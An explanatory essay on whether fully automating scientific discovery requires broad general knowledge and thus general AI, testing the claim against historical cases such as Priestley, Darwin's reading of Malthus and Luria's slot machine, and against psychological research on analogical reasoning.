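# Does scientific discovery need general knowledge? Analogies between distant fields, and whether language models' breadth is enough

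## What is the argument that discovery needs general knowledge?

Scientists have often solved a problem in one field with an idea from another field or from ordinary life. Some people conclude that a machine able to do all of science would have to know something about everything, and would therefore have to be generally intelligent. An early example comes from the study of electricity. In 1766 the English chemist Joseph Priestley, following up an observation of Benjamin Franklin's, electrified a tin cup and hung two small balls of pith inside it. The balls did not move. Priestley knew from Newton's work on gravity that a hollow sphere of matter exerts no net pull on a body inside it. If the body is nearer to one side, it has a small patch of shell close by and a larger patch farther away on the opposite side. The area of the patch grows with the square of the distance, while the pull of each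 bit of shell falls with the square of the distance, so the pulls from the two sides cancel. Priestley therefore suggested in 1767 that electric attraction also weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published measurements that confirmed an inverse-square law.

The argument that people build on such cases has four steps:

1. Important discoveries have often used knowledge from outside their own field.
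2. Nobody can tell in advance which outside knowledge a problem will need.
3. So a system that is to make all such discoveries must know something about everything.
4. Such a system would be a general human-level AI.

This argument is reconstructed from pieces that circulate separately, and none of the sources discussed below sets out the whole chain. Step 1 is the oldest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* quotes Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that analogy had helped in every discovery not due to "mere accident". His claim is stronger than step 1 because it covers every non-accidental discovery, but weaker because the analogy can be between neighbouring phenomena in the same laboratory. Step 2 is hard to dispute for individual cases. For example, the biologist Salvador Luria had no professional reason to think about slot machines until one gave him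 the idea for an experiment on bacteria.

### Analogy and recombination

Distant knowledge can help in two ways. One is analogy, which carries a structure over from one domain to another. Suppose a café owner whose lunchtime queue blocks the door remembers a toll plaza where cars with an electronic tag have their own lane. She then opens a separate till for customers who only want coffee. The toll plaza is the *source*, the familiar domain that she takes the idea from, and the queue is the *target*, the problem she applies it to. *Retrieval* means bringing relevant stored knowledge to mind (or, with a language model, into its output) when it would help with a problem. The café owner had driven through the plaza hundreds of times, but that knowledge didn't help her with the queue until she recalled it while thinking about the problem. *Mapping* means matching the relations in the source to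 those in the target so that conclusions carry over. Tagged cars correspond to coffee drinkers, drivers hunting for coins to people ordering lunch, and lanes to tills, so a separate till means quick customers no longer have to wait behind slow ones.

Her analogy with the toll plaza is a *far analogy*, whose source lies in a distant field or, for a scientist, in everyday life. If she had copied the express checkout at the supermarket next door, she would have used a *near analogy*, whose source lies in the same or an adjoining field. The line between near and far is a matter of judgement. Priestley's analogy from Newton looks near to a modern reader because gravity and electricity are both part of physics. It was surely farther in 1767, when people studied electricity largely by rubbing glass tubes.

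No analogy guarantees its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they share a further one, and that this support can be strong or weak. Priestley's analogy was inexact because his tin cup was not a sphere. It gave physicists a law worth testing, but they still had to test it.

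The other way is *recombination*, which means joining facts, tools or methods from different fields, whether or not anyone sees the fields as alike. Someone who loosens a stubborn price label with a hairdryer combines a bathroom tool with a fact about glue, without needing to see any likeness between labels and wet hair. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a scientific case. Eve, a laboratory robot for early-stage drug development, found that triclosan, an antimicrobial compound common in toothpaste, may help against malaria. The finding applies the same compound to a new problem, without carrying over anything about how toothpaste works.

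To recombine ideas, a system needs access to the right item, and searching a long enough list will sometimes find it without any understanding of where it came from. To draw an analogy, the system has to understand how things relate to each other. Priestley could not have drawn his if he had known only that Newton had proved some theorem about shells.

### Knowledge, know-how and agency

*Breadth of knowledge* means knowing something usable about many fields and about everyday life. It leaves out *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Laboratory work involves a lot of tacit knowledge. *Airalogy* (2025), a paper on a platform for research data, gives the example of genetic editing in mice, where an AI could propose hundreds of imaginative methods but no robot then available would let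 it handle a live mouse skilfully.

*General agency* is the ability to choose goals, plan, act and correct course over long periods in any domain. The café owner has an ordinary amount of it. She decided to open a café, found the money, rewrote the menu when the first one failed, and could have used the same ability to do something quite different. Her neighbour may know far more than she does but never have finished a project.

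A task is *AI-complete* if only a system with general human-level intelligence could fully automate it. Working as a personal assistant might be one such task, since the next request could concern a visa or a quarrel with a cousin. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with *NP-complete*, from the theory of computation. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP that every other NP problem can be translated into, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral dissertation makes the parallel claim that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve the rest.

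The parallel is loose. Many problems in AI have no mathematical formulation, so the translation can't be proved, and calling a task AI-complete is only a conjecture. Such conjectures also have a poor record. Researchers once called computer vision and machine translation AI-complete, but language models now translate well without general agreement that they have human-level intelligence. Step 4 proposes that making all discoveries is AI-complete too.

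### From some discoveries to all

The cases offered as evidence for step 1 show that some discoveries used distant knowledge, but step 3 is about all discoveries. A system that is to make every discovery needs all the knowledge that any of them requires. This total comes close to "something about everything" only if the knowledge required is spread across every field. Stories like Luria's cannot establish that, partly because few people collect stories about discoveries that needed nothing from outside their field. Penicillin looks like one that needed only bacteriology and good judgement. As Musslick and colleagues tell it, mould got into one of Alexander Fleming's dishes by accident, and instead of discarding the dish he noticed that the bacteria were dying.

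Cases also show what knowledge a discoverer used, which may be more than the discovery required. Priestley inferred the inverse-square law for electric force by analogy with Newton's shell theorem. Coulomb reached the same law using a balance that measured small forces by the twist of a wire. He also knew Newton's work, so the two routes were not wholly independent. Where a second route exists, not knowing the outside idea may delay a discovery without preventing it.

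Step 3 also sets a requirement that no human being meets. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a paper on AI agents that run studies with human participants, notes that many fields now produce thousands of articles a year, probably too many for anyone to keep up with even one discipline. Science as a whole still covers these fields because the knowledge is spread across many people. The "system" in step 3 might therefore be a large group of specialists, human or artificial, none of whom knows much outside their own speciality.

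A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that the more a system knows, the more discoveries it can make. This is much easier to believe, but it doesn't lead to step 4, because a system that makes some discoveries with some breadth need not be general. One such system is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It comes up with research ideas, writes code, runs experiments and analyses the data. So far it works only in computer science, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls fully autonomous discovery "an aspirational horizon".

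### From knowledge to general intelligence

Step 4 overlooks the difference between having knowledge and being generally intelligent. A large public library covers more subjects than any scientist knows, but it can't make discoveries. People have made much the same complaint about language models, which had been trained on an enormous amount of text and seemed to have discovered nothing.

One published essay, in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, comes close to linking the two. It says that extracting and representing knowledge is one of the main bottlenecks in automating science, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a general human-level AI) could do this for all domains. But that is the converse of step 4, and it does not imply that breadth would bring general intelligence. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) likewise treats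 the inability to work across diverse fields as a significant barrier to independent AI scientists, though the work it describes combines physical experiments with computing, so knowledge is only part of what is needed.

Most writers who tie automated science to general intelligence don't argue from breadth of knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch is the clearest example. In a 2012 essay, excerpted in the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he considers a program that is supposed to produce new explanations of dark matter. If the programmer specifies the task with a list of acceptable explanations, nothing the program prints will be new, because the programmer had to create each explanation to write the list. Deutsch treats a program that could create new ones as a genuine AGI. His argument rests on the ability to create explanations, which a program could lack even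 if it knew everything on record. In a later exchange with Sam Altman of OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he emphasized choosing one's own motivations.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a more practical argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They reviewed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and guessed that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for 6 of them, including only one of the five most important. They think the others require skills such as handling samples and equipment, coordinating with people, and completing long projects, and that an AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too. Some of these guesses are disputable (for example, that planning and directing studies of disease takes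 more than abstract reasoning). But even if they are all correct, they would show that full automation of research needs agency and physical skills, which is a different requirement from knowledge of many fields.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, separate an "easy problem", optimising towards a goal that specialists have already specified, from a "hard problem", coming up with the problem in the first place. They judged the hard problem to be beyond the discovery algorithms of the time because it requires continually revising concepts under poorly defined constraints. Step 4 follows from this only with the added premise that only a general intelligence can revise concepts in this way. That premise is nearly true by definition if we use one informal definition of general intelligence, which is whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory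 when they evolved for neither. Step 4 is then safe for any system that can take up every science, but only because of how general intelligence was defined, and the argument no longer involves breadth of knowledge.

Karnofsky, by contrast, explicitly allows for something narrower than AGI in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He describes PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which might be one system or a collection. He imagines separate AIs that learn to write papers or to judge whether a paper is original, with "manager" AIs to allocate the work. Eric Drexler had made a related case in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, in which many distributed AI services, rather than one unitary agent, automate AI research. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the comprehensiveness of the services serves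 the same function as the "G" in AGI. Both men still rely on generality, since a collection that covers all of science is general as a whole, but they deny that a single agent must have it. Deutsch could answer that some part of the collection must still come up with the new explanation, and that dividing the labour does not explain how to build that part.

An older school of thought saw discovery as less mysterious. The 1987 book *Scientific Discovery* broke it down into problem-solving tasks and presented four types of program that rediscovered many laws of physics and chemistry. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* calls the method general in theory but limited in practice. Rediscovery is also easier than discovery, because the programmers already know there is a law to find. Musslick and colleagues assess automation one task at a time, considering the quality of the inputs, the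 computation and hardware involved, and how subjective the goal is. They rate choosing a research question as difficult to automate, partly because its inputs include colleagues' opinions and news articles, which slightly supports the case for breadth.

This disagreement affects whether forecasts should place general AI before fully automated science. If making all discoveries is AI-complete, fully automated science cannot arrive before general AI, and Epoch AI expects a broad range of routine jobs to be automated first. If Karnofsky and Drexler are right, science could be automated earlier by combining narrower systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that automating AI research alone would make AI progress much faster.

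## Did famous discoveries depend on distant fields or everyday experience?

Step 1 of the argument, that important discoveries have often used outside knowledge, rests mainly on a few famous stories. Johannes Kepler compared the force that moves the planets with light, James Clerk Maxwell compared electric force with a flowing fluid, Charles Darwin read a book about human population, Salvador Luria watched a slot machine, and George de Mestral pulled burrs off his dog. Each took an idea from elsewhere, but the sources range from advanced physics to everyday experience. The stories were also recorded at different times. Darwin made a note within days at most, while Luria told his story in print more than twenty years later.

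### Kepler's light and Maxwell's fluid

Kepler wanted a physical reason for the speeds of the planets. Saturn's orbit is nearly ten times as wide as the Earth's, and Saturn takes about 29 years to complete it, so it moves at about a third of the Earth's speed. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596) Kepler suggested that the Sun drives all the planets and that its power weakens with distance, as light does. He returned to the comparison in *Astronomia Nova* (1609) to answer the objection that nobody can detect anything in the space between the Sun and a planet that could move the planet. He replied that light also travels from a lamp to a wall without being noticed until it reaches the wall.

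Kepler also looked for places where the comparison fails. He asked whether one planet could block the force from reaching another, as it can block sunlight, and concluded that the force must be related to light but not light itself. Light spreads in all directions and so weakens with the square of the distance, as he had explained in his 1604 book on optics. But he thought the planetary force spread only in the plane of the planets' orbits, so a planet twice as far away would receive half the force.

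Much of this was wrong. A planet needs no push to keep moving, and the Sun pulls it inwards instead of pushing it round. But the mistaken rule led Kepler to a correct law. If a planet moves more slowly when it is farther from the Sun, the time it spends on each short stretch of its orbit grows with its distance. Kepler needed to add up many of these distances, and as a shortcut he measured the area that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out. This gave him the law that the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

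Kepler found the elliptical orbit through Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars and several years of calculation, not through the comparison with light. During those years he threw out a promising model because it missed Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky. His knowledge of light was also specialist, since he wrote his book on optics while he was struggling with Mars. People drew different conclusions from the analogy. The French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau argued in 1645 that such a force, if it existed, ought to weaken with the square of the distance, as light does. Isaac Newton later derived the area law and the elliptical orbits from his laws of motion without comparing the force to light, although he knew from Kepler which results to aim for.

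Maxwell drew his analogy from an even closer field. Michael Faraday had pictured magnets and electric charges as surrounded by lines of force, like the curves that iron filings make around a magnet, but he had no mathematics for them. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (1855–56), Maxwell imagined an incompressible fluid flowing along the lines. The direction and speed of the flow correspond to the direction and strength of the force, and a source of fluid corresponds to a positive charge.

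Suppose a quantity *Q* of fluid wells up from a point every second. The fluid can't pile up or vanish, so the same quantity crosses every sphere drawn around the source each second. A sphere of radius *r* has an area of 4π*r*², so the fluid crosses it at a speed of *Q*/(4π*r*²). At twice the distance the speed is a quarter as great, the same inverse-square relation that Coulomb's law gives for electric force. Maxwell had recovered this relation by imagining a fluid in which each bit affects only its neighbours, with no force acting across empty space. He warned that the fluid was "merely a collection of imaginary properties".

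Fluid flow was specialist knowledge, but it was a standard subject at Cambridge, where Maxwell had studied mathematics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had already published a similar comparison between electricity and the flow of heat in 1842. The evidence for Maxwell's analogy doesn't depend on his memory, because the analogy is the content of his paper. The imaginary fluid described only steady forces, and Maxwell needed about another decade, and a quite different mechanical model full of spinning vortices, to arrive at his equations and the conclusion that light is an electromagnetic wave. The Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz published his own electromagnetic theory of light in 1867, starting from known equations for electric currents and assuming that electrical effects take time to travel. So physicists would probably have reached the theory without the fluid, though perhaps some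 years later.

### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

Darwin opened his first notebook on species in July 1837. As he recalled in *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, he soon saw that breeders change animals and plants by choosing which ones reproduce, but he didn't understand how selection could work in nature, where nobody chooses. Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* gave him an answer. Malthus argued that a human population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, so a thousand people would become 16,000 in a century. Since food doesn't increase at that rate, he concluded, hunger and death must hold the numbers down.

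In an entry in *Notebook D* dated 28 September 1838, Darwin applied this to every species. He pictured "a hundred thousand wedges" forcing their way into the gaps in nature and thrusting out weaker ones, and he wrote that the purpose of this wedging must be "to sort out proper structure". Scarcity could thus have the same effect as a breeder's selection. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he then abandoned an earlier theory of species that he had based on reproduction.

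This was the kind of thing an educated Englishman picked up from general reading, so it was neither specialist nor everyday knowledge. Darwin said that he read Malthus "for amusement", and the book was already in its sixth edition. He had met the principle before, in William Paley's *Natural Theology* as a student and in a work by Alexander von Humboldt in 1833, apparently without seeing how he could use it. By 1838 he had fifteen months of notes on species and was, in his own words, "well prepared". Part of the idea was also available in Darwin's own field. In the same notebook entry he mentioned the botanist Augustin de Candolle, who had written energetically about the warfare between species. Malthus seems to have shown him how severe that warfare had to be.

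The notebook makes this one of the best-documented cases, but Herbert explains in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* that the pages had been lost and were published only in 1967. Before that, people relied heavily on Darwin's autobiography, written in 1876, which wrongly dates the reading to October. More importantly, Darwin recalled seeing "at once" that favourable variations would survive and unfavourable ones would not. The 1838 entry describes the pressure and the sorting but doesn't spell out the part about variations, so he may have remembered the idea as clearer than it was that day.

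How much Darwin took from Malthus is still disputed. The American anthropologist Loren Eiseley claimed that Darwin's real inspiration was the zoologist Edward Blyth, as The New York Review of Books discussed. That would make the source very near to Darwin's own field rather than fairly distant. A seminar speaker at the University of Queensland argued that Malthus mattered mainly to Darwin's theory of morality. Given what Darwin wrote at the time, I doubt that either claim rules out Malthus's influence on the discovery, but it clearly didn't come from that one reading alone.

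Darwin still had a great deal of expert work to do. He wrote a 35-page pencil sketch of the theory in 1842 and a 230-page version in 1844, spent eight years studying barnacles, and didn't publish *On the Origin of Species* until 1859. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, sent him an essay that Darwin said contained "exactly the same theory as mine". Wallace had thought of the idea that February during a fever, on Ternate or, as Beccaloni thinks more likely, on neighbouring Halmahera. Like Darwin, Wallace later credited Malthus, and he pointed to about 150 pages of Malthus's work on the causes that keep populations down in different parts of the world.

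Both men who worked out the theory had read Malthus. This could mean that the theory needed him, or that he was so widely read that any two English naturalists would probably have read him. If both are true, the theory did need an outside idea, but a widely known one. The physician William Charles Wells doesn't seem to have needed Malthus. In a paper that he read in 1813, Wells suggested that people who resisted local diseases better would multiply at the expense of others, and he argued from the way farmers improve their livestock. He applied the principle only to human populations, and hardly anyone noticed.

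### Luria's slot machine

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria survived and their descendants resist the virus. In the early 1940s biologists disagreed about how these survivors became resistant. Some thought that contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought that a few had already become resistant by chance mutation, and that the virus killed the rest. Luria tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria in growing cultures but seemed to get a different answer every day, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America.

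A slot machine usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot. Luria saw that the number of resistant bacteria in his cultures might vary in the same way. Each culture was like one play, and a jackpot was like a mutation that happened early enough for the mutant to leave many descendants. The erratic counts that had been spoiling his measurements could therefore be the evidence he was looking for.

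If resistance comes from contact with the virus, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving when the experimenter adds the virus. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events and has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean. With a mean of 10, most cultures would have between about 4 and 16 resistant bacteria.

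If mutations happen earlier, their timing strongly affects how many resistant bacteria there are at the end. *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) gives the example of a culture that doubles ten times, where a mutation after eight doublings leaves 4 resistant bacteria. By the same arithmetic, a mutation after the first doubling leaves 512.

If one bacterium doubles ten times, there are 2^*k* bacteria after *k* doublings. Each has a small chance *p* of mutating, and each mutant will have *s* = 2^(10−*k*) descendants at the end. The expected number of resistant bacteria from that generation's mutations is *p* × 2^*k* × *s*, which is always 1,024*p* because early mutations are rarer but leave proportionally more descendants. The variance uses the square of *s*, so it is *p* × 2^*k* × *s*², or *s* times the mean. For mutations after the last doubling, *s* is 1 and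 the variance equals the mean, as it would if the virus caused the resistance. For mutations after the first doubling, the variance is 512 times the mean.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, worked this out for continuous growth and compared two kinds of count. As a control, they took ten samples from a single culture, where both hypotheses predict a variance close to the mean. Then they counted resistant bacteria in cultures that had grown separately. These are six of their experiments:

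| Experiment | What they counted | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 11a | 10 samples from one culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 samples from one culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 17 | 12 separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |
| 23 | 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In experiment 16, eleven of the 20 cultures produced no resistant colonies, while three produced 206 of the 227 resistant colonies. Experiment 23 had 87 cultures, with a mean of 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture. Twenty-nine of them had none, and four had more than 200 each. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the chance of finding none in a given culture would have been e^−28.6, or about one in 2.6 trillion.

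Luria and Delbrück could also estimate the mutation rate from the empty cultures. If cultures have *m* mutations on average, a fraction e^−*m* of them will have none. Here the fraction was about a third, so *m* was 1.10. With 240 million bacteria in each culture, that comes to roughly three mutations per billion bacteria per division. The cultures varied more than the theory predicted. In experiment 23 the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 2.8 times the mean, where they had calculated 1.5. They attributed the difference to an excess of large families from early mutations. The extra variation makes the contact hypothesis less plausible.

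The experiment required more than a knowledge of slot machines. Luria had to start each culture with so few bacteria that he was unlikely to include a resistant one, grow it, and spread it on plates thick with virus. Max Delbrück, who had trained as a physicist, supplied the mathematical theory, and Luria himself had dabbled in physics under Enrico Fermi in Rome. Physics and statistics are therefore at least as likely as gambling to have been the outside knowledge that mattered most. Luria was also lucky in his bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan point out that the strain had no working CRISPR-Cas system, a bacterial defence against viruses that would probably have made the results harder to interpret.

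Luria's story changed over the years. *Origins of the Luria-Delbruck Experiment* (Carr, 2026) reproduces his 1966 account, in which he remembered watching several colleagues gamble at the Bloomington Country Club. In that account he also quoted from a letter of 20 January 1943 in which he described the experiment to Delbrück, but the passage he quoted doesn't mention a slot machine. In his 1984 memoir he remembered only one colleague, who hit a jackpot of about three dollars in dimes while Luria was teasing him about his losses. The memoir dates the scene to February, as does the National Library of Medicine, which can't be right if Luria had already described the experiment in January.

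The order of events also differs between Luria's accounts. In his memoir, quoted by Qiao (2025) in *Velvet Stamp*, he set up the experiment the morning after the dance, had his results on Tuesday, and then wrote to Delbrück. In an earlier recollection, reproduced by Memorial University, he did the first experiment on a Sunday, after Delbrück had written to him on 21 January. The memoir's version is neater, but the slot machine comparison does date from around the time of the experiment. In their 1943 paper, which reached the journal in May, Luria and Delbrück compared the distribution of resistant bacteria with the returns from a fair slot machine. They didn't say that the machine had suggested the experiment, but at least one of them had the comparison in mind within months.

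Other researchers later answered the same question without the slot machine. Qiao describes how Howard Newcombe grew bacteria on plates in 1949, smeared the bacteria on some of the plates, and then sprayed every plate with virus. If resistant families already existed, smearing would scatter their members and produce more colonies, and it did. In 1951 Joshua and Esther Lederberg pressed a velvet-covered block onto a plate of bacteria and stamped copies onto plates coated with virus. Resistant colonies appeared in the same places on each copy, so the resistant bacteria must have been on the original plate. These researchers had the advantage of knowing what Luria and Delbrück had found. But their methods needed no statistics, and somebody would probably have settled the matter within a decade or so anyway.

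### Burrs and a snake

Velcro is the clearest example of an idea from everyday experience, though it is an invention rather than a scientific discovery. According to the usual story, the Swiss engineer George de Mestral came back from a hunting trip in the Alps with burdock burrs stuck to his clothes and his dog. He looked at one under a microscope and saw tiny hooks that caught in loops of fabric and fur. He copied almost the whole mechanism, with hooks on one side and loops on the other, so the analogy was much less abstract than Maxwell's fluid or Luria's jackpots.

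De Mestral took years to develop Velcro. Cotton hooks wore out, so he switched to nylon, and he had to work out how to weave loops, harden them with heat, and cut each one into a hook. The United States granted him a patent on a "velvet type fabric" in 1955. The walk that is said to have given him the idea is much less well documented. Some accounts date it to 1941 and others to 1948, and the familiar version seems to come from publicity after the product had succeeded. An engineer could also have reached the design by trying to make many tiny versions of the hooks and eyes that tailors had used for centuries, but it is hard to say whether anyone would have done so without the example of the burr.

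The German chemist August Kekulé told the most famous story of a discovery. Benzene has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms, which puzzled chemists because a simple chain of six carbons holds fourteen hydrogens. In 1865 Kekulé proposed that the carbons form a ring. Twenty-five years later, at a celebration in his honour in Berlin, he said that he had dozed off by a fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail.

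Kekulé may have been telling the truth about his dream, but there is little evidence to check his story against. John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky argued in the 1980s that he had made it up, while other historians of chemistry have defended him. Kekulé also knew of a possible source within chemistry, an 1861 booklet in which the Austrian teacher Josef Loschmidt drew benzene as a circle. The circle may have been only a placeholder for an unknown structure, so it doesn't prove that Kekulé borrowed the ring, but it weakens the case that he needed to dream of a snake to think of one.

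Even if the dream was real, the snake contributed only the idea that a chain can close on itself. Chemists still had to test the ring by making compounds and counting them. If the six positions are equivalent, replacing one hydrogen with chlorine should give a single compound, and replacing two should give three, with the chlorines adjacent, separated by one position, or opposite. Albert Ladenburg objected in 1869 that Kekulé's alternating single and double bonds would give two compounds with adjacent chlorines, and so four in all. Kekulé answered in 1872 that the single and double bonds keep changing places.

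### Selection and hindsight

These stories are a poor sample of discoveries. If a hundred chemists dream about molecules and one dream happens to match a real structure, only that chemist has a story to tell.

Most failed analogies are forgotten, but one of Kepler's is remembered because he is famous. His 1596 book, which compared the Sun's power with light, mainly argued that the spacing of the six known planets follows from the five regular solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on), nested inside one another. This idea also came to astronomy from another field, and it was wrong. It would be forgotten if a less successful astronomer had proposed it, as would biologists' comparisons with slot machines that led to no discovery. To find out whether distant ideas help, one would have to count the failures too, along with the discoveries people made without such ideas.

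Memory also distorts accounts of discovery. Once we know an outcome, we tend to see it as more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. A scientist who already has the answer can search the past for a moment that resembles it, and will probably find one. Darwin noticed something similar in himself. He was later astonished that he had at first overlooked both the problem of why related species grow more and more different and its solution. He also made a rule of recording any fact that told against his theory, because he found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

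Later admirers can also embellish the story of a discovery. Van Wyhe (2023) objects to the popular picture of Wallace travelling to the Malay Archipelago to solve the mystery of species. Wallace wrote at the time that he was going to collect specimens, and van Wyhe says historians have repeatedly found that such tales of a scientific quest were romanticised in retrospect. Records made at the time are the best protection against this, so Darwin's notebook is better evidence than Kekulé's speech. For the same reason, it is useful when someone publishes a connection between fields before anyone has tested it, as the information scientist Don Swanson did in 1986 when he proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder.

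There is also some bias in the other direction. Scientists rarely explain in their papers where an idea came from, so some distant sources must have gone unrecorded. People also tend to remember a single moment better than what they learned gradually. Luria could describe a dance in detail, but it would be much harder to say when he had learned from physics to expect a pattern in random counts. Outside knowledge acquired gradually may be more common in discovery than the anecdotes suggest, though it usually comes from a neighbouring science or from a colleague like Delbrück.

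Judging by these cases, step 1 is true if "often" means a good many times. The cases give much less support to the idea that discoveries depended on distant knowledge. Kepler and Maxwell used physics that they already knew as specialists. Natural selection, the electromagnetic theory of light and the origin of resistant bacteria could each plausibly have been discovered in at least one other way. Where the outside idea came from ordinary life or general reading, many people had come across it. Thousands had read Malthus, far more had played slot machines, and almost anyone who has walked a dog through long grass has had to deal with burrs. Far fewer people knew the scientific problem well. Very few, for example, had spent months getting inconsistent counts of resistant bacteria.

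## How do people find and use a distant analogy?

To use a distant analogy, a person who knows a useful source still has to retrieve it from memory, map it onto the target, infer something new about the target, and check whether the inference is true. Psychologists have studied these steps in experiments and, less often, by watching scientists at work. Their results suggest that retrieval is usually the hardest step when the source is distant, and that scientists use distant analogies less often than the famous stories imply.

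### Mapping the solar system onto the atom

The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out the best-known account of mapping, structure-mapping theory, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She starts by observing that a good analogy doesn't need many shared features. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to drive something else. Their shapes and sizes don't matter to the analogy.

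Gentner therefore separates *attributes*, which describe a single object (the Sun is yellow), from *relations*, which connect two or more objects (the planet revolves around the Sun). A *higher-order relation* connects other relations, as when the Sun's pull on a planet causes the planet to revolve around the Sun.

Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911 that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus, and teachers often explain his model by comparing the atom with the solar system. In Gentner's theory, a student who hears this comparison does roughly the following:

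1. She matches the objects, so that the Sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron.
2. She discards the attributes. The Sun is yellow, but she doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow too.
3. She tries to keep the relations. The Sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, so she supposes that the nucleus attracts the electron and is more massive than the electron.
4. She prefers relations that belong to a connected system, which Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*.

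The systematicity principle explains why the student ignores some relations. The Sun is hotter than the planet as well as more massive, but nobody takes the comparison to mean that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. If the Sun has mass *M* and acceleration *A*, and a planet at distance *R* has mass *m* and acceleration *a*, then the force between them is

*F* = *GMm*/*R*² = *ma* = *MA*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. It follows that *a*/*A* = *M*/*m*. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so the Earth accelerates about 333,000 times as much and does nearly all the moving. If the Earth were the heavier of the two, the Sun would revolve around it. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution thus all depend on one another, while temperature doesn't appear in the equation. The hydrogen atom has an equation of the same form, with electric charges taking the place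 of the masses in the formula for the force, and its nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as its electron. Gentner doesn't suppose that the student knows these equations. A vague sense that force, mass and motion go together is often enough.

Suppose the student knows that the nucleus is heavy and attracts the electron, but not how the electron moves. She can now copy the missing relation from the solar system and infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

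She still has to evaluate this conclusion, which turns out to be a poor one. According to classical physics, an orbiting electric charge gives off radiation, so the electron would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. Planets have no comparable problem. Niels Bohr avoided this problem in 1913 by allowing electrons only certain orbits, and physicists later gave up the idea of definite orbits altogether. The analogy produced a reasonable guess, but the student needed to know some physics of electric charges to discover what was wrong with it.

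Gentner's theory also clarifies what makes an analogy near or far. A close analogue of our solar system might share attributes with it, such as a yellow, medium-sized star, as well as relations, such as planets revolving around that star. The atom is a distant analogue because it shares relations with the solar system but hardly any attributes. Many analogies fall in between, and the number of attributes two things share strongly affects whether one brings the other to mind.

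### The general and the tumour

The student in this example was told to compare the atom with the solar system, but a scientist with an unsolved problem has to think of the source herself. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker to test whether people can do this. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. What should the doctor do?

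One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that the radiation is strong only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, and he had prompted both.

Gick and Holyoak gave students a story with the same structure as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the paths through the body.

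The experiments differed in whether the students had the story in front of them and whether anyone told them that it might help:

| What the students had | Number of students | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised with two others, and a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorised with two others, and no hint | 15 | 20% |
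| The story memorised by itself, and no hint | 17 | 41% |

The 76 and 20 per cent include incomplete versions of the solution. The most informative comparison is between the 92 and 20 per cent, which come from the same experiment. Both groups memorised the stories for what they thought was a memory test, then had a few minutes' break before seeing the tumour problem. The hint didn't say which story to use or how. Of the 15 students given no hint, 12 said afterwards it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspected only one had really noticed the analogy and used it.

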